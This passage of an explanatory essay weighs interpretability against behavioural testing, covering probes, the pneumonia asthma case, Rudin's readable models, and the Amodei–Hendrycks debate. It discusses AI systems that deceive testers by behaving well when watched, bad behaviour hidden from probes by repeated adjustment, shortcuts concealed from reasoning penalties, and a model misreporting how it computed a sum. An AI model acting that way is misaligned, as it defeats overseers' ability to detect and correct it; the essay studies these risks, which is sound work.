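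Another commenter supports Gao, arguing that if developers repeatedly adjust a model until a probe stops finding bad behaviour, they may be left with bad behaviour that the probe can't find. Penalties on written reasoning can similarly hide shortcuts. Someone who understood the cause could correct it directly and would depend less on the detector. This is a good reason to want deeper explanations, but no one has yet shown that a detailed explanation of a large model stays more reliable than a probe under such repeated adjustment.

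The two sides disagree less in practice than their names suggest. Gao accepts that pragmatic methods are more useful in the short term, and his critic wants ambitious research to continue as part of a wider effort. The evidence so far favours the pragmatic side on current models, since the internal methods that have helped developers needed only a rough idea of the cause. But it doesn't show which kind of knowledge will last. Barez and colleagues also say it is unclear whether present methods are good enough for the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

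### Goodfire's work inside OpenAI

A larger trial of interpretability is beginning at OpenAI. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, names Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will study its models and safeguards from within the company. Goodfire's researchers will analyse the models' internals to monitor training runs, find the causes of faults and study alignment, according to the plan as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make the models safer, but Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work goes on.

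According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI had already explored buying Goodfire. Its leaders spoke with the startup several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. Goodfire reportedly turned down the acquisition. Mowshowitz welcomes the new agreement but thinks it looks more like contract work than an independent evaluation.

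The results are not out yet. To show that a published explanation of a fault led to a better model, OpenAI would also have to report what it changed because of Goodfire's findings, and whether its usual tests and retraining would have fixed the fault anyway.

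## Does a model have to be explained before it is relied on?

Most people who rely on a model will never try to improve it. A doctor or a bank only has to decide whether to act on its outputs. People who want an explanation first are usually worried about a fault that testing would miss.

### A false lesson about asthma

The best-known example is a large research project from the mid-1990s that used machine learning to predict pneumonia patients' risk of dying. The aim was to let hospitals admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of patients they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability.

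The researchers nevertheless decided not to use the networks on patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that they were also testing a program that learned readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors told the team that the pattern was probably real, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, another account of the case. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used a model that had learned this pattern to decide admissions might have sent home the people who most needed treatment.

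Nobody found this rule in the neural networks. The researchers assumed the networks had learned it too, since they were trained on the same data. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. They chose logistic regression, in which anyone could see the misleading weight on asthma and change it.

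Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets with a method that is both readable and accurate. It gives each patient a score,

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for certain pairs of inputs,

and converts the score into a risk of death, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Each term is a curve or chart that doctors can look at. The baseline is about −2.2, which means a risk of 10%, and being 86 years old adds 0.35. Suppose that asthma subtracts 0.3. An 86-year-old whose other terms are all zero then has a risk of 13.6% without asthma and 10.4% with it. A doctor who sees the asthma term can set it to zero, which brings the risk back to 13.6%, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk.

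On 4,352 test patients, this model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two methods that are much harder to read. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model lost little accuracy, if any. It learned the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, two similar patterns that the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

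### Was the black box to blame?

The philosopher Alex John London interprets the case differently. The rule about asthma correctly predicted what happens to patients under ordinary care. The mistake would have been to use it to predict what would happen to a patient if the hospital sent them home. In Pearl's notation, the records give P(death | asthma), but the decision depends on P(death | asthma, do(send home)).

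Suppose that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, and that 25% would die without it. If nearly all of these patients get intensive care, the records show a death rate close to 5%. No model that learns only from these records can find the 25% rate, however readable the model is. Caruana and colleagues say that a similar model isn't causal, and that human experts have to work out the causes behind its predictions.

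Emily Sullivan, a philosopher of science, argues more generally that our understanding is often limited by a lack of evidence linking a model to the world, which she calls link uncertainty, rather than by the model's opacity. In the asthma case, a complete description of the neural networks might have shown that they connected asthma with survival, but it wouldn't have included the role of intensive care, which the doctors supplied. Sullivan's point matters more to people who want to learn about pneumonia from a model than to people who want to know what the model itself will do.

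London recommends that developers test a model on its exact intended task and restrict it to that task. This is sensible, but in the asthma case it would have been a dangerous way to discover the problem. Tests on old records would have made the networks look good, because the patients with asthma in those records had received intensive care. A clinical trial would have exposed the fault only by sending people with asthma home. Doctors caught it before anyone was harmed because they could read the rule.

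They caught it because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. An equally misleading pattern in a less familiar condition might be mistaken for a discovery. In Caruana and colleagues' model, the risk also jumps at ages 67 and 86. They suggest that retirement may explain the first jump, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but they can't rule out that the second jump is an artifact of the model.

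### Many models with the same accuracy

Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that when people's health or freedom is at stake, developers should build models that people can understand, rather than explain black boxes after the fact.

She first points out that such an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. The simpler model can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the black box. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong about the black box in the other 10% of cases, and users can't tell which ones.

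A model that imitates another may rely on different inputs, even if their predictions always agree. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both inputs are correlated with race in American data, so a second model could predict the first one's outputs fairly well from race. Its explanation would be "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", although the original model doesn't use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made a mistake of this kind in 2016 when it claimed that COMPAS, a program that American courts use, depended on race.

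The other part of her argument is that people usually give up little or no accuracy by choosing a readable model, at least when the data is a table of meaningful entries such as age or income. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person. An algorithm called CORELS found a model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences,
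- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

On records from one county in Florida, the two have similar error rates. The longer form also gives clerks more chances to make typing mistakes. If they get 1% of the entries wrong, 73% of forms with 130 entries will have at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

This comparison doesn't show that three rules can match a neural network, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin's better evidence comes from a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO required entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Her group instead entered a model that was readable throughout, and she reports that black boxes did no better on the data.

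Rudin uses the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy is within some small margin of the best, to explain why an accurate simple model might exist. If the data can't distinguish between a great many models, at least one of them is probably simple. D'Amour and colleagues' fifty image classifiers, which had nearly equal scores but different faults, are a small sample from such a set. D'Amour and colleagues saw this variety as a danger, but Rudin sees it as a chance to choose a simple one.

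In AIhub's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin says that she and her collaborators have since proved results of this kind under very general conditions. The reason is noise in the outcomes. Whether a particular person will be arrested depends on many things that no dataset includes, so even the best model is often wrong, and its advantage over a simple one is hard to detect. For instance, in a test on 1,000 people, an accuracy of 66% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

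Finding the simple model can be difficult, though. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases to be added. There are so many possible lists that checking them all could take longer than the age of the universe, and CORELS is practical only because its designers proved that it can skip most of them. Rudin accepts that readable models often take more computation and expert time, but considers this a small burden compared with the harm of a wrong decision about parole.

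Readability can also raise accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid from records so messy that her first model, a black box, recommended repairs that made no sense. When the data was held fixed, the algorithms she compared differed by at most 1%. But when she showed simple models to the power engineers, they found errors in the data and in the models, and the corrected models did better than the black boxes had.

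Rudin suggests that, for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to use a black box if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Customers could then see how much accuracy, if any, they would lose by choosing a readable model.

### Images and language

A short list of rules about pixels would be useless, because a pixel is not meaningful in the way an entry like age is. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen call simple, understandable models laudable where developers can build them, but say they are difficult to build for text or images. Rudin's group has tried to make neural networks more readable. One of its designs recognises birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat, and adding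 up the similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they are based on.

The comparisons are part of the computation, so they don't have the weakness of an explanation added afterwards. But the layers that compute how similar two patches are remain an ordinary neural network, so a user learns that the network matched one head with another, but not whether the match was based on shape, colour or lighting.

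*Many Near-Optimal Interpretable Models for High-Stakes Machine Learning Deployment and Discovery* describes a network that estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from differences between her two breasts on a mammogram. It performs nearly as well as the best existing models, and radiologists can examine and judge the same differences. Such a design depends on someone having found one measurement that contains most of the information needed for the prediction.

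Rudin offers no alternative for language models. She told AIhub that researchers have "no idea how to make large language models interpretable", because they don't know what interpretability would mean for such models. Her argument from noise is also weaker here. Text is hard to predict, but companies have trillions of tokens to train and test on, so they can measure very small differences between models. These differences can matter, as they did between Gopher and Chinchilla. A model simple enough to read would predict far too poorly to belong to any useful Rashomon set.

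Rudin's proposed rule would still affect some uses of language models, because it applies to tasks regardless of the technology used. If a bank had a language model decide on loans, a regulator could ask how well a table of points based on income and debts would have done. The rule would not restrict black boxes for tasks where no readable model works, such as translating a letter. Rudin also accepts them where mistakes matter little, or where a person can check the output, as when a program outlines the organs in a scan and a doctor corrects the lines.

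### Drugs without a known mechanism

London's main argument against requiring explanations comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. They had good evidence that these drugs work, and it would have been wrong to withhold them until someone found out why. On this view, it would also be wrong to withhold an accurate model just because nobody can explain it.

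Doctors have also relied on convincing explanations that were wrong. For years surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the disease from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London therefore trusts careful tests more than explanations. He calls a blanket preference for simple models "a lethal prejudice". If a simpler model is less accurate and misses more cases of a disease, choosing it harms patients.

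Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, answer that a program's accuracy benefits patients only through what their doctors do. Experts often ignore an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes, especially if they can't understand it. Suppose doctors by themselves are right 80% of the time, a black box 95% and a readable model 90%. If doctors follow the black box in half of their cases and the readable model in nine out of ten, without regard to whether the model is right, they decide correctly 87.5% of the time with the black box and 89% with the readable model.

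With other numbers the black box would do better, so this is a question for experiments. Ghassemi pointed out that explanations also carry a risk, because they can make people trust a system too much. Hatherley and colleagues object to putting accuracy first in every case, just as London objects to putting simplicity first, but Hatherley and colleagues don't claim that hospitals should reject black boxes.

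The comparison with drugs holds only if developers test models as thoroughly as drug companies test drugs. In a randomised trial, researchers intervene by choosing at random who gets the drug and then count recoveries or deaths, so the trial shows what the drug causes. A score on held-out data shows only how often a model's outputs match recorded answers. London does ask that hospitals adopt a model only after trials that measure patients' health, and there would be a case for treating a model that passed such a trial like aspirin.

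Even a good trial supports a drug only for patients and conditions like those in the trial. Similarly, the networks that recognised COVID-19 from marks on X-rays would have kept passing tests on images from the same sources. Even if a developer can draw test cases from exactly the situations in which people will use a model, passing every test doesn't show that serious mistakes are rare enough. If the model makes no serious mistake in n independent tests of this kind, we can be 95% confident that its rate of serious mistakes is below about 3/n. After 1,000 such tests, the rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 serious mistakes in a million uses.

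That may be acceptable for a program that reads one kind of eye scan, since its future inputs will resemble its past ones and developers can leave the program unchanged. A chatbot gets requests that nobody foresaw, some from people trying to make it fail, and its developer may replace it within months. The bound doesn't apply when users choose requests to cause mistakes. A record of good results is much weaker evidence for a system like this than for lithium.

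In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a position between the two sides, arguing that opacity in medical models is a problem to the extent that it keeps people from making sure a model works in new settings or from making good decisions with it. A hospital that can do both by testing has less need for an explanation.

### Are people any easier to explain?

Doctors and judges can't fully explain their decisions either. Zerilli and colleagues (2019), whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, observe that people are often mistaken about their real motives and make up reasons afterwards. If we accept a radiologist's judgement without examining her brain, it seems unfair to demand more of a program. On this view, Claude 3.5 Haiku made a common human mistake when it explained how it added 36 and 59 by describing the method taught in school instead of the one it had used.

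No doctor could completely explain their own judgments, which is a good objection to requiring a complete explanation from a model before using it. It doesn't show that doctors and models should be held to the same standard. If one radiologist consistently misses something, a colleague with different training and experience may notice it. When thousands of hospitals use the same model, they all miss the same things, and running the model again won't help.

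A model's decisions are also easier to explain than a person's in some respects. Researchers can rerun a model on the same case in seconds with only the defendant's age changed, which nobody can do with a judge, who would remember the first decision. It therefore isn't unreasonable to expect more explanation from a model. Hatherley and colleagues consider the opacity of human decisions a powerful argument against a total ban on opaque systems, but note that readable models may still have advantages that justify choosing them.

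### What people want reasons for

The philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether there is a black box problem at all. Pedeferri (2021) summarizes her argument in *Against Interpretability*, which shares its title with her paper. Krishnan first says that nobody has defined "interpretable" well. Defining an interpretable model as one that people can understand doesn't specify whether they should understand the prediction, how the model produced it, or the grounds for thinking it correct.

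Krishnan argues that a causal account of a network's output can be true without giving any reason to believe the output. She compares such an account to a person who, asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons fired. She also argues that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as reliable or fair decisions, and that there may be other ways to achieve them. According to Pedeferri, she doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for giving up the concept of interpretability. Pedeferri thinks explanations are still important for checking whether a system is reliable and for respecting people's right to know how it assessed them.

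The complaint about definitions has less force when researchers define exactly what they want to explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. Woodward's standard is also precise, but an explanation that meets it may not justify anything. For example, knowing that a side marker caused a diagnosis of COVID-19 explains the diagnosis but is also a reason to distrust it.

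Krishnan's point about aims is more persuasive. A bank that wants to know whether its model treats men and women equally can compare approval rates, or change the sex on an application and run the model again. Neither check requires an account of the model's internal parts. The second does provide a causal explanation, though, so her argument makes it unnecessary here to look inside the model, but not to ask about causes.

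The law sometimes requires reasons for a decision, however accurate it is. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that the customer has a right to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula doesn't satisfy this, but it may be enough to show how far different data would have changed the result, which is very close to Woodward's account. Rudin had complained that European rules left it unclear whether an explanation must be faithful to the model, and the ruling partly resolves this. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulations require lenders who refuse credit to state their specific main reasons. An applicant who knows the reasons can correct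 a wrong entry or contest the decision, and a bank's overall accuracy doesn't help with either.

### Systems that act without supervision

Much of the medical debate assumes that a doctor will look at the output before anything happens. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, is about systems that act for long periods without supervision.

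Amodei compares training an AI system to growing a plant, in which people choose the soil and the trellis but not the exact shape. A tendency to deceive people or seek power might therefore arise without anyone intending it. He argues that behavioural tests are least reliable for this kind of fault, because a deceptive system could behave well when tested. He likens such testing to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Testers also have trouble finding requests that get past safeguards, because they can only discover them one at a time.

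He also expected systems as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, and thought they would be central to the economy and national security. He considers it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". He wrote that there was not yet solid evidence of deception or power-seeking outside somewhat artificial experiments, so his argument rests on the possibility that models will behave this way and on how hard that would be to notice.

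The word "totally" leaves room for disagreement, because people can now explain some fragments of how language models work. Amodei says that interpretability isn't all or nothing and that every advance helps. That is a reason to do more research, but it doesn't settle how much a company should understand about a system before releasing it. He also lists economies and the development of the human brain among the things that people understand in principle but not in detail, and sometimes control. So he can't hold that people must always be able to explain something in detail before relying on it. His argument depends on the possibility that AI systems could mislead the people who test them.

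Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied the following month with *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), published in AI Frontiers. They argue that people may never be able to explain deep learning models part by part. Meteorologists predict the weather without following every molecule, and psychologists explain decisions without tracing every neuron. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If a description that short captured what the model does, developers could have built a far simpler model.

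Rudin argues for simple models from almost the same premise, that a perfect explanation could replace the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that no simple model exists for the most capable systems. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago.

This is a convincing argument against expecting a one-paragraph explanation of a whole model, but few people need one. Biologists' knowledge of the cell fills libraries, and a doctor looks up the part relevant to one disease. Similarly, a small circuit can be enough to explain one behaviour of a language model, as with Arora and colleagues' verb circuits.

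Hendrycks and Hiscott argue more convincingly that any summary leaves out exceptions, and that a system's worst failures are likely to be among them. In their example, Google DeepMind researchers spent months in 2023 finding the parts of Chinchilla that carried out one task, and those parts did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In another study, a neuron in BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but it responded to a different kind when researchers tried another collection of texts. Inspecting only typical behaviour would give little protection against the faults that Amodei fears.

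The two sides agree more than the title of the reply suggests. Hendrycks and Hiscott also want people to look inside models, but at patterns of activity across many neurons instead of at single neurons and circuits. They call this approach top-down, and report that researchers have used it to make models more honest and harder to manipulate. Anthropic published a method of this type, persona vectors, later that year. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that the "MRI for AI" Amodei hopes for fits their approach better than his, since a brain scan shows which regions are active without tracing a thought through every neuron.

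Amodei describes an early trial of such inspections. One team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a fault, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. The exercise doesn't show that they needed the tools, and a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

This kind of inspection is useful only while it is independent of training. Amodei compares it to a test set and warns developers not to train a model on the inspection's results or consult them too often while adjusting the training.

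He didn't propose that governments mandate such inspections, because in 2025 it wasn't clear what a law should require. He wanted companies to disclose how they test their models before release, including any use of interpretability. Anthropic's target was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. A company could meet that target without being able to explain most of what its models do.
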